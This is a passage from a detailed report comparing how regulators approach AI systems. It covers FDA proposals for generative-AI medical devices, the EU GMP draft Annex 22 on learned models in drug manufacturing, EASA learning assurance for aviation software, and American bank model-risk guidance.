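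Patients' protection would depend on how many conversations clinicians review. If an after-care program held 50,000 conversations a month and clinicians reviewed 200 at random, an update that raised the rate of dangerous advice from 1% to 3% would raise the expected number of dangerous conversations in the review from two to six. An alarm set at six would rarely go off falsely, but it would miss the change in almost half of all months, and every month about 1,000 more conversations would include dangerous advice. Reviewing 1,000 conversations would almost certainly reveal the change in the first month. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for a study only if the FDA sets the size of the review as firmly as it would have set the size of the study.

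Lenz doubts the FDA will go through with it. The agency's guidance on premarket approval and De Novo applications already allows some remaining questions to be settled with data collected after a device goes on sale, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data in place of earlier evidence. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out the monitoring proposals, while the proposals on testing before sale seem to fit its existing processes.

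In a small pilot called TEMPO, the FDA already lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### When the model belongs to someone else

A device maker would be responsible for a foundation model in its product, as it is for any third-party component, even if it cannot inspect the model. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A model developer would send the agency confidential information, which device makers could refer to in their applications with the developer's permission. The file could cover the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, results for subgroups, safeguards, and commitments to give notice of updates.

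Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this in MedTech Dive to the practice for drugs, where a firm that makes gel capsules can show the FDA its formula without showing it to the drug company that buys the capsules. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

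The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, developers have little incentive to disclose, as the FDA recognises, and medical devices may be a small market for a company that sells a general-purpose model to every industry. Innolitics hopes that developers will compete for device makers by offering good documentation. Second, the file is confidential from the device maker too, so the company that has to list the ways its product could hurt someone may not be able to see the known failures recorded in it.

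A file also would not stop the model from changing. The FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to a supplier's update. The maker could negotiate a contract that requires notice, or pay for access to a fixed version, though suppliers eventually retire old versions. It could also run its benchmark every night and compare the results, which Innolitics first proposed to the agency in 2024. A nightly test would reveal a broad change in behaviour but could easily miss a rare one. The FDA's options for handling updates range from a note in the maker's quality system to authorisation before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

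### The replies

The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to the RAPS news report *GenAI*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports looking at independence and consequences together. It objects to using the grid to decide a product's legal class or route, which the law already governs. It also wants objective criteria and worked examples, because the difference between informing and directing isn't obvious and companies could describe similar products differently.

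The Chamber's main worry about the grid is sharp boundaries. If a small difference in how a company describes a function led to much heavier requirements, companies would design products around the boundary rather than the risk. This worry has some basis, since makers already shape products to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction under the decision-support rules. The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. To avoid sharp boundaries, it would also have to vary the evidence it asks for by degree, and it has not yet said how.

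The Chamber also rejects the word "competency", which it thinks suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Such tests make sense because an examiner can fairly assume that a doctor who understands pneumonia also understands related illnesses, but cannot safely assume the same of a language model. But users may also ask about other things, so the maker would still have to show that the program recognises requests outside the tested tasks. Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be verification and validation under new names. She also criticises the FDA for not explaining how a maker should first write the requirements from which its pass marks follow.

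The Chamber argues that a program is not riskier merely because a patient uses it, and software that collects questions for the next appointment does differ greatly from software that changes a dose. The FDA worries that patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. That is a reason to examine products for patients more closely, but it doesn't determine how risky each one is.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that organisations of doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers, not clinicians, accountable for the safety and performance of their tools, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. The American Medical Association has called for oversight in proportion to risk. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring. She told MedTech Dive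 that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but that in her experience this is "not always happening", and that hospitals still have to vet the tools they buy.

Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers market them for health. The discussion paper would not achieve that, because a general chatbot without a medical intended use can answer thousands of questions about chest pain without being subject to the rules that would apply to the after-care program.

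Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA's power over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and fear confusion between regulators. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. The more closely the FDA's test resembles a medical licence, the harder it becomes to say whether the agency or the states should decide if software may practise medicine.

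The device industry and the medical profession already disagreed about whether new rules were needed. After an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI in November 2024, the trade association AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated regulatory pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

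### The United Kingdom's AI Airlock

The MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, has been working on the same questions with individual products. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a supervised scheme in which a few companies test AI devices alongside the regulator to find where the existing rules cause difficulty. Taking part does not give a company permission to sell its device.

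The MHRA announced five products for the pilot in December 2024. One, from Philips, uses AI to write part of a radiology report, and another, from Automedica, answers clinicians' questions from official guidelines. A third, from Newton's Tree, monitors other AI products for drift. The pilot focused on statements that a model invents, explanations that clinicians can use, and monitoring after release, and found that companies need clearer guidance on all three. It did not produce a pass mark that the maker of the after-care program could adopt, and was unlikely to with so few products, each with its own purpose. In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in health care.

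## Using learned models in drug manufacturing

Regulators approve medicines and inspect the factories that make them, but they do not normally approve the factories' software. A drug company can therefore use a learned model on a production line without filing the kind of application that a device maker needs, unless the change affects something in the company's application to sell the medicine. The company must still validate every computer system that can affect product quality and keep the evidence for inspectors. It has more freedom than the maker of the X-ray program but less certainty, because it may not learn whether an inspector accepts its evidence until it has paid for the system and sold medicine that depended on it.

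### What a drug maker has to validate

Testing the finished medicine is not enough to prove its quality. A sterility test, for example, destroys the vial, so a company cannot test the vials it sells. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding rules for making medicines, therefore requires process validation, in which the company shows that its process reliably produces medicine that meets the specification. The company works out which settings matter, such as temperature or mixing time, and makes several full-size batches under close observation. It then keeps checking new batches for signs that the process is changing.

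Annex 15 of the EU's GMP guidelines covers this work and generally accepts three consecutive good batches as a minimum. It also covers equipment, which companies qualify in stages. For a camera inspection machine, installation qualification shows that the right camera, lamps and software version are in place. Operational qualification shows that the machine works at the limits of its range, such as the fastest line speed. Performance qualification shows that it works with the real product in ordinary production. PIC/S (2026) and EMA are revising the annex, mainly to extend it to makers of active ingredients. The final text is due in April 2028, according to GMP Publishing's news item *EMA* (2026).

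Annex 11 requires companies to validate computer systems, control changes to them and check their suppliers. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that regulators last updated the annex substantively in 2011 and did not write it with machine learning in mind. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a proposed revision would tighten the rules on suppliers, security and audit trails (logs of who created, changed or deleted a record). Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that the revision drew about 2,900 comments, which regulators had sorted but not yet reviewed in detail by April 2026.

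In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper. Companies must validate the system, restrict access to it and keep a time-stamped audit trail. The rule dates from 1997, but it also applies to records that a learned model creates. If a model's classification of a camera image determines whether a vial can be sold, the company should be able to show an inspector the classification, the model version and the name of anyone who overrode it.

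These rules largely let companies choose how to validate their systems. Many follow GAMP 5, a guide that the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) published in 2008 and revised in 2022. As Sonawane and Baviskar describe it, the amount of validation work under the guide depends on the system's complexity and its possible effect on patients, much as it does under the FDA's computer software assurance guidance for device makers. A standard product used unchanged needs the least work, and custom software needs the most. A model trained on images of a company's own vials is closest to custom software. ISPE has since published a separate GAMP guide to AI, which covers the life cycle of AI systems and the duties of manufacturers and suppliers, according to GMP Publishing's *ISPE*.

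### Why a locked classifier passes more easily

Drug makers routinely validate processes that vary. A potency test that uses living cells gives different results when repeated, and inspectors accept it if the company knows how much the results vary and keeps the variation within limits. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes validation as a claim about continuity, meaning that earlier test results still apply because the system is essentially the one the company tested.

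A company can easily support this claim for a locked model that sorts vials into "accept" and "reject", because it has to reopen the validation only when something changes. Each decision is also right or wrong, so the company can count the errors. With an adaptive model, the company would have to revalidate after every round of learning or show in advance that further learning could not make the model unacceptable, and there is no standard method for showing that.

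*Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from IFPMA, the international association of research-based drug companies, acknowledges that GMP typically assumes locked algorithms and reports that most current factory applications use them. It suggests that adaptive models could eventually rely on post-approval change management plans, the drug industry's counterpart to the predetermined change control plans used for medical devices.

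### A camera that rejects defective vials

Some jurisdictions require makers of injectable drugs to inspect every filled glass vial, because a crack can let in bacteria and a glass splinter can end up in a patient. Human inspectors are slow. Conventional image software is faster but often rejects good vials, for instance when it classifies an air bubble as a particle.

If one vial in 10,000 is defective, a batch of 100,000 contains about ten bad vials. Software that wrongly rejected 3% of the good vials would reject about 3,000 of them, which the company would have to discard or have people inspect again. A learned model with a false rejection rate of 0.3% would reject only about 300. The company therefore has a commercial reason to want the model, but it first has to show that the model doesn't let more bad vials through.

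Suppose it wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the model detects at least 99% of defective vials. If the true rate were only 99%, the chance of detecting all of n defective vials would be 0.99ⁿ. The company needs enough vials to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

Rounding up gives 299 defective vials with no misses. At the natural rate of one in 10,000, the company would have to inspect about 3 million vials, or 30 full batches, to find that many. It would also need another reliable way to recognise them. Manufacturers therefore make sets of defective vials by cracking glass, adding fibres or particles and fitting stoppers badly.

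Even a very good model can fail a test that allows no misses, so a company may prefer to test more vials and allow one or two misses.

| Misses allowed | Defective vials needed | Chance of passing if true detection is 99.5% | Chance of passing if true detection is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

All three tests support the same claim. The company has to choose one before testing, because if it kept adding vials after a miss until the result looked acceptable, the actual confidence would be lower than stated.

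### What draft Annex 22 would require

The rules above contain nothing specific to learned models. While revising Annex 11 in 2025, the European GMP inspectors decided to write a separate annex on AI, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). They and PIC/S published a six-page draft of it, Annex 22, in July 2025. The draft covers learned models in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The vial camera is clearly a critical application.

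The draft would have the company divide the model's inputs into subgroups, such as by defect type and severity, production site or machine, and test enough examples of each. With a 99% target for every group, five types of defect would need 1,495 prepared vials. But the target may differ between groups, provided that the model performs at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors find 80% of the faintest glass particles, the company could set an 80% target for that group, and 14 detections out of 14 would be enough to support it.

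Drapeau objects that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. Drug makers probably have measured it for visual inspection, because they already use prepared defects to qualify their inspectors. The objection is stronger for work such as reviewing batch records, where few companies know how many mistakes their staff miss.

The company would also have to keep the test data away from the people who train the model. It would store the data in one controlled place, with no copies elsewhere, and log who opened it and how many times it was used in a test. If a plant has too few staff to separate the roles, someone who has seen the test data may work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The company would normally need different defective vials for training and for the final test. It also couldn't reach 299 by photographing 30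 vials ten times each, because ten pictures of one crack are not independent evidence. The draft discourages artificially generated test data, which would limit the use of computer-made pictures of cracks.

Prepared defects can also make a test misleading. Suppose technicians opened vials to insert glass particles, then resealed them by hand. The model might learn to recognise hand-sealed caps, pass the test perfectly and miss particles in production. The draft would require the system to record which features led to each decision in the test, for example with a heat map, and a person to review them before approving the results. If the heat map highlighted the cap, the reviewer would know that something was wrong. This check works well for vials because the defect's location in the image is known.

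The draft also recommends logging the model's confidence in each classification and considering an "undecided" result when confidence is very low. If the camera system returned "undecided" for 1% of a 100,000-vial batch, people would have to inspect 1,000 vials. The company could not count all the defective vials among them as detected, because an inspector might miss some.

Once the camera is in use, the company would have to assess any change to the model, the machine, the process or the vials, such as a new glass supplier, and justify any decision not to retest. It would also have to monitor performance, which could decline if the lighting deteriorates (the draft's example), and check whether the inputs still resemble those it had planned for.

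Here a factory has a large advantage over a hospital because it can produce test cases on demand. The company can run 50 known defects through the machine before every batch. If three or more misses trigger an alarm, the company would have an 89% chance of noticing that detection had fallen from 99% to 90%, and would get a false alarm in about 1.4% of runs. The check would not show whether the machine misses kinds of defect that aren't in the set, such as rubber fragments from a new make of stopper, so the draft also calls for monitoring the inputs.

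Some companies will test a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. The draft would then have them monitor that person's training and performance, as they would for any other manual process, and perhaps have the person check every output. Testing the model less could therefore create permanent work for staff.

### The excluded models and the objections

The draft would exclude generative AI (including large language models), adaptive models, and models that can give different outputs for the same input from critical applications. It would let companies use generative AI for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for the output.

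A model can satisfy the rule on identical inputs and still give inconsistent results for the same vial. The vial camera satisfies the rule because the same image always gets the same score. But two photographs of the same vial are never quite identical, so the camera could still reject a vial on one pass and accept it on the next. A language model set to always give the same answer to the same input would also satisfy the rule, but the draft would still exclude it by name.

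EMA received about 1,300 comments on the draft. The trade groups mainly argue that regulators should judge an application by its risk and controls rather than prohibit a technology outright. ISPE (2025) objected that the draft splits uses into critical and non-critical, although risk comes in degrees and existing international guidance sorts models into three levels by their effect on product quality. It also complained that the draft never explains what counts as a "direct" impact, so cautious companies might treat almost everything as critical. IFPMA called the draft prescriptive and restrictive, and warned that its effect could spread well beyond Europe through PIC/S. LifeFactFuture, a Finnish research and industry consortium, feared that European companies would fall behind American ones (*LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*).

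These groups represent or work with companies that want to use the technology, but ISPE's point about "direct" impact is hard to answer. A model that suggests which past faults resemble a new one does not act on the product, yet an investigator who follows a bad suggestion could release a contaminated batch. The draft gives no way to decide whether such a model has a direct impact.

Removing the exclusion would not by itself make generative models usable, because the rest of the draft would still apply. Drapeau finds four requirements that a company could hardly meet with a model it rents from a supplier. The company can't prove that its test documents were absent from the training data without knowing what that data contained. When it asks the model to explain an answer, it gets more generated text, which may not reflect how the model reached the answer. The probabilities the model assigns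 to words do not measure whether a statement is true. And the supplier may change the model without the company noticing.

His alternative is based on how factories treat people, who also vary from day to day. A company would qualify a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a defined task, and would repeat the qualification if the person, version or task changed. It would test the reviewer with planted errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. This is practical and resembles how manufacturers already qualify visual inspectors. But a wrong figure in a fluent report may be harder to spot than a crack in a vial, and Drapeau accepts that reviewers' tendency to trust automated output adds to the difficulty.

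### The workshop and the state of the draft

EMA held a workshop on these objections on 30 June and 1 July 2026. It asked experts about "guardrails", which are checks around a model that block or flag bad outputs. EMA wanted to know whether guardrails can reliably catch invented data and how they stay effective when the underlying model changes. It also asked what happens when an outside supplier controls them, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

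The first day was open, and on the second the drafting group met privately to review what it had heard. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists lead speakers from industry bodies on all six topics, although EMA had also invited academics and regulators. The expert report that EMA expects from the workshop may therefore be stronger on what companies want to do than on independent evidence that guardrails work. Holding the workshop suggests that EMA is willing to soften the exclusion, but it has not committed to doing so.

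In February, EMA (2026) expected the final Annex 22 to be published by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027. PIC/S had not announced adoption by the start of December, and its September revision of the GMP guide changed only the annex on reference samples. Annex 22 is therefore still a draft without legal force. A company that installs a vial camera now must satisfy the 2011 version of Annex 11, but it would be sensible to keep its test vials separate and record its subgroups as the draft proposes, because that evidence would be hard to recreate later.

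### The FDA's warning letter of April 2026

On 2 April 2026 the FDA sent a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan, a warning letter with a section headed "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing". According to the letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each batch, and had not adequately reviewed these documents. It had also sold drugs without validating its manufacturing process. When inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known validation was required because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

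The company had already stopped making drugs. The FDA did not object to the use of AI itself, but told the company that if it resumed production and used AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit would have to review and clear any output or recommendation. The quality unit is the department that US rules make responsible for approving procedures and releasing batches.

According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time the FDA had cited a drug maker for improper reliance on AI in its GMP duties. The agency's earlier AI-related warning letters were about whether a product was a medical device (Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026)). Little can be inferred from the case about how the FDA would treat a validated vial camera, because inspectors also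 found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. These would have been serious violations whether or not AI had written the paperwork.

The FDA and the European draft may differ on generative AI. The FDA would let a company use it to draft a master production record if the quality unit checked the record properly. In Europe, an inspector could decide that the record directly affects product quality, since it fixes the ingredients and the steps. Drafting it would then be a critical use, and human review would not make it acceptable. Another inspector might treat the drafting as ordinary office work and the reviewer's approval as the critical step.

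### AI evidence in drug applications

A company may also want to put a model's results into its application to sell a medicine, for example to predict how long the product will stay stable or to justify the way it controls production. The regulator then judges the model's evidence before approval. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on this, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers manufacturing as well as clinical studies. It proposes seven steps:

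1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and the other evidence the company will rely on.
3. Assess the risk of the model.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

For the vial camera, the question might be whether the vials in a batch meet the limits for visible defects. The risk depends on how much the model influences the answer and on the consequences of a wrong decision. A missed crack is always serious, but the model has less influence if inspectors recheck a sample of the vials it accepted. If the evidence for the model is too weak, the company can test further, add other checks or give the model a smaller role.

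The FDA's draft therefore has no counterpart to the European list of excluded models, and ISPE asked EMA to consider a graduated approach like the FDA's. The FDA's approach may bring companies little practical gain. As Drapeau points out, a factory anywhere that exports to the EU must meet European GMP, so a company that supplies both markets from one production line would have to follow the stricter rule.

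If a company describes its model in detail in its application to the regulator, it may need permission to change the model later. Keeping those details in a file at the factory for inspectors does not create this obligation. IFPMA identifies the division of information between the application and the factory file as a key issue, particularly for medicines already on sale.

EMA and the FDA jointly published *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* in January 2026. The ten principles include a clear context of use, good data governance, testing in proportion to risk and management of the model throughout its life. They set no thresholds, and IFPMA notes that they do not specifically address manufacturing. Potter reports that Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of GMP inspectors, told an industry conference that draft Annex 22 broadly matches the principles, and that two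 FDA staff sit on the group drafting the annex.

The two agencies are also preparing a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms, which they planned to publish in the last quarter of 2026. Even "validation" needs an agreed definition, since ISPE asked EMA to stop using the word in Annex 22 for the tuning of a model during development. The European regulators have also discussed proposing a worldwide guideline to ICH, the body through which drug regulators and companies agree on common technical rules, but decided to finish their own guidance first.

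## Aviation and banking

Aviation and banking regulators rely on different evidence that a system works. An aircraft maker mostly has to show that it developed its software properly, because nobody can fly enough hours to measure a very small risk of disaster. A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with later defaults, so its supervisors focus on whether someone independent makes that comparison and acts on it. With learned models, aircraft engineers cannot write the detailed requirements that certification normally starts from, and lenders may struggle to explain why a model turned a customer down.

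### How certifiers check airborne software

Most companies certify airborne software by following DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to comply with their regulations, though it is not law. The company first works out the worst effect a software failure could have. That sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the company must show evidence of meeting.

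| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition inside every decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Slight inconvenience or extra work | 26 | No minimum |

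At the three highest levels, engineers write requirements for the software, break them down until a programmer can code directly from them, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They also derive the tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran and which parts they missed. If no test ran a piece of code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

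Suppose a warning must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet, the landing gear is up and the flaps are set for landing. The three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough at Level A. In one test all three conditions are true, and the warning should sound. In each of the others a different single condition is false, and the warning should not sound. These tests show that each condition affects the result by itself.

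The method finds code that departs from its requirements but is much weaker at catching bad requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software worked as Boeing had designed it, pushing the nose down in response to readings from one faulty sensor.

### Why covering a neural network's code says little

Suppose a camera system finds the runway during an approach and shows the pilots whether the aircraft is lined up with it. The code that runs its neural network is short. In each layer, it multiplies numbers, adds them up and replaces negative results with zero. A single photograph will probably run every statement and take every decision both ways, so the company could report full coverage after one test. Coverage would be the same if the company replaced the trained weights with random numbers, even though the system could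 no longer find a runway.

DO-178C allows a company to keep data in a separate file from the code, and a company could try to treat a model's weights this way. It would then have to verify that the values in the file are correct. An engineer can verify a table of runway lengths by looking each one up, but this is not possible for weights.

Recording which of the network's units each image activates does not help much either. A network with 1,000 units that can each be on or off has about 10³⁰¹ possible patterns, and no requirement specifies which patterns matter. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write a standard for AI, and the committee began by documenting such gaps. Its analysis, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI.

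### Three billion flight hours

A company might propose to skip the development evidence and simply test the runway system until everyone trusts it. For large aircraft, certifiers expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the company has to fly until that chance falls to 5%:

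T = ln 20 ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.0 billion hours

Three billion failure-free hours is about 342,000 years of continuous operation for one aircraft, or several decades of flying by all the world's airliners together. A thousand test rigs running day and night would take 342 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and any change to the software would mean starting again.

Certifiers therefore do not ask for a measured failure rate for software. They apply the one-in-a-billion figure to the design of the whole system, including hardware faults, and rely on the development process to assure the code. Nobody has proved that meeting 71 objectives makes software this reliable. The argument that it does rests on engineering judgement and a long record of safe flying with software that people wrote by hand.

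Less critical systems need far fewer test hours. For failures that would only burden the crew, the usual limit is about one per 100,000 flight hours, which takes about 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. A hundred simulators could complete those in about four months, though the result would count only if the simulated approaches resembled real ones. This is a good reason to introduce learned components in less critical roles first, as EASA proposes.

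### Learning assurance and the operating domain

EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, explained that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system fully by passing requirements down from one level of design to the next, and that the model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training. The agency's answer is learning assurance. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes it as EASA's equivalent of the development assurance that traditional software needs. In outline, the maker of the runway system would do the following:

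1. State what the system is for, how accurate it must be and what the pilots do with its output.
2. Define the conditions in which it will operate.
3. Collect and label images that represent those conditions, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and the final test.
4. Train the model, record how, and fix the weights.
5. Test the model on the final set, and on images with blur, glare or dirt on the lens.
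6. Load it onto the aircraft's computer and test it again, since rounding the weights to fit the hardware can alter the results.
7. Monitor it in service and record where it performs worse than expected.

Much of this would be familiar to the maker of the X-ray program, but the second step goes further than an intended-use statement usually does. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned part. The operational domain might be daylight approaches to paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility. The operational design domain has to describe the model's inputs, such as the range of distances, angles and brightness in the images.

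Writing the domain down lets the company estimate how much data it needs. Suppose the engineers choose six properties, such as distance, approach angle, sun position, visibility, runway surface and camera temperature, and divide each into five bands. That makes 15,625 combinations, and 100 images of each would come to about 1.6 million. Even if the system got all 100 images of a combination right, that would show only that its error rate for that combination is below about 3%. In practice the company would have to argue that results from neighbouring combinations support each other, and a reviewer would have to judge whether they do.

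A defined domain also lets engineers build in checks that run during flight. Ordinary software, certified in the usual way, could switch the runway display off at night or above a certain distance, but not in response to a condition the aircraft doesn't measure, such as fresh tyre marks hiding the painted centreline. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raised a similar worry in *Navigating the Runway*, an article published by Halldale for the aviation training industry. It warned that a system at the limits of its domain may stop giving answers or invent them without telling the user.

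EASA's guidelines give developers no further guidance on defining these domains, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes its own method. EASA has also managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of meeting the agency's objectives. *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report, names the partners as Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They studied how to show that data are complete and representative, that a model performs well on new data, and that it remains stable under small disturbances.

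The cockpit association rejects "black box" systems for uses such as flight control, and argues that calling a system "AI" does not justify a lower level of control or understanding. EASA agrees that AI cannot lower safety expectations. They disagree about what counts as understanding. Learning assurance, like a device maker's records, cannot show why the model gave a particular answer, so anyone who insists on that explanation will not accept a large neural network, however well documented it is.

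### The joint standard

The SAE and EUROCAE committee has been working since 2019 on the document that companies would use in practice, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The document would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional code. The committee opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

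The document's publication date has slipped at least twice. EUROCAE at one point listed 31 December 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they were aiming for June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists 31 December 2026 and still describes the document as a draft, with a committee meeting set for 7 December. Reports on worked examples, supporting information and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

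The title has also changed, from a "process standard" for aeronautical products "implementing AI" in the 2025 draft to "considerations" for systems "implemented with Machine Learning". The narrower wording fits what the committee can plausibly cover, since it has put reinforcement learning in a separate report.

The FAA has also been studying "overarching properties", an approach more flexible than DO-178C's fixed list of objectives. An applicant argues that the defined behaviour is the right one, that the product does what the definition says, and that anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a research report, uses this approach for a learned system at the most critical level. The last claim is still hard to support for a learned model, because nobody can say which of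 its weights are extra.

### EASA's rulemaking in late 2026

EASA has no final rules on AI yet. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the framework will later extend to other techniques, including generative AI.

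EASA told Halldale that under the proposal it would at first restrict how critical an AI system may be, and would not allow a certified system to keep learning in service. The company would retrain the model on the ground and introduce each new version through a documented change. Similarly, MAA (2025), from Britain's military aviation regulator, recommends that early applications use fixed models that run within a defined domain.

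EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) divides the work into four parts:

| Part | Planned consultation | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| General specifications for AI | Late 2025 | 2027 |
| Accepted ways of meeting them, with guidance | 2025 | 2027 |
| Changes to aviation rules in the areas named in the AI Act | Early 2026 | 2027 |
| Changes in other areas, such as aerodromes | Late 2026 | 2028 |

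The third part is already late. Comments on the first proposal closed in March, but by 10 September EASA had not published its responses or the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Aircraft makers already have the arrangement that medical device companies asked for, in which the AI Act applies mainly through the sector's own law, but even after three years of work, the final rules will not be ready before 2027.

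EASA (2026) is extending its technical guidance and asked for comments by 12 August on a new version of its concept paper that covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with no person present. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that share decisions with people. This is a second-hand report of a forecast, and the proposed rules contain no such date.

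For now, developers seem to be choosing modest roles for AI. In September EASA picked ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition for aviation AI. AVweb describes three of them: a program that helps crews compare options while the pilot decides, one that analyses safety reports, and one that helps engineers with certification paperwork. A tool used on the ground may avoid the heavier requirements altogether, since EASA says a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

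### Model risk management in American banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, set prices, detect fraud and estimate losses. The main American guidance on controlling these models used to be SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

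Its central idea, carried over from 2011, is "effective challenge", which means that people with the knowledge to criticise a model, the independence to be objective and the standing to force a change should examine it throughout its life. For example, if a bank replaced its old scoring formula for personal loans with a learned model, a separate team would examine the choice of data and method, test the model on loans that the developers did not use, and compare its predictions with what borrowers later did.

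The bank would normally finish this validation before first using the model. If it needs the model urgently, it may start earlier with extra safeguards, such as a cap on the number of loans. It would add the model to an inventory of all its models, so that managers can see, for example, that five of them depend on the same data. The bank also needs to validate any model it buys, even if the seller won't reveal the code.

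Continuing review of a model is easier for banks than for hospitals, because banks learn which borrowers defaulted without a separate investigation. If the model predicts that 4% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, the bank expects about 400 defaults, give or take 20. If 460 default, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the bank has to wait a year for these outcomes, and a recession could produce the same excess even if the model is sound. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

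The new text is looser than the old one in several ways:

- The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new guidance leaves the timing to the bank, according to the model's purpose and importance.
- The definition of a model now covers only "complex" quantitative methods, and leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules.
- The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
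- They say that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

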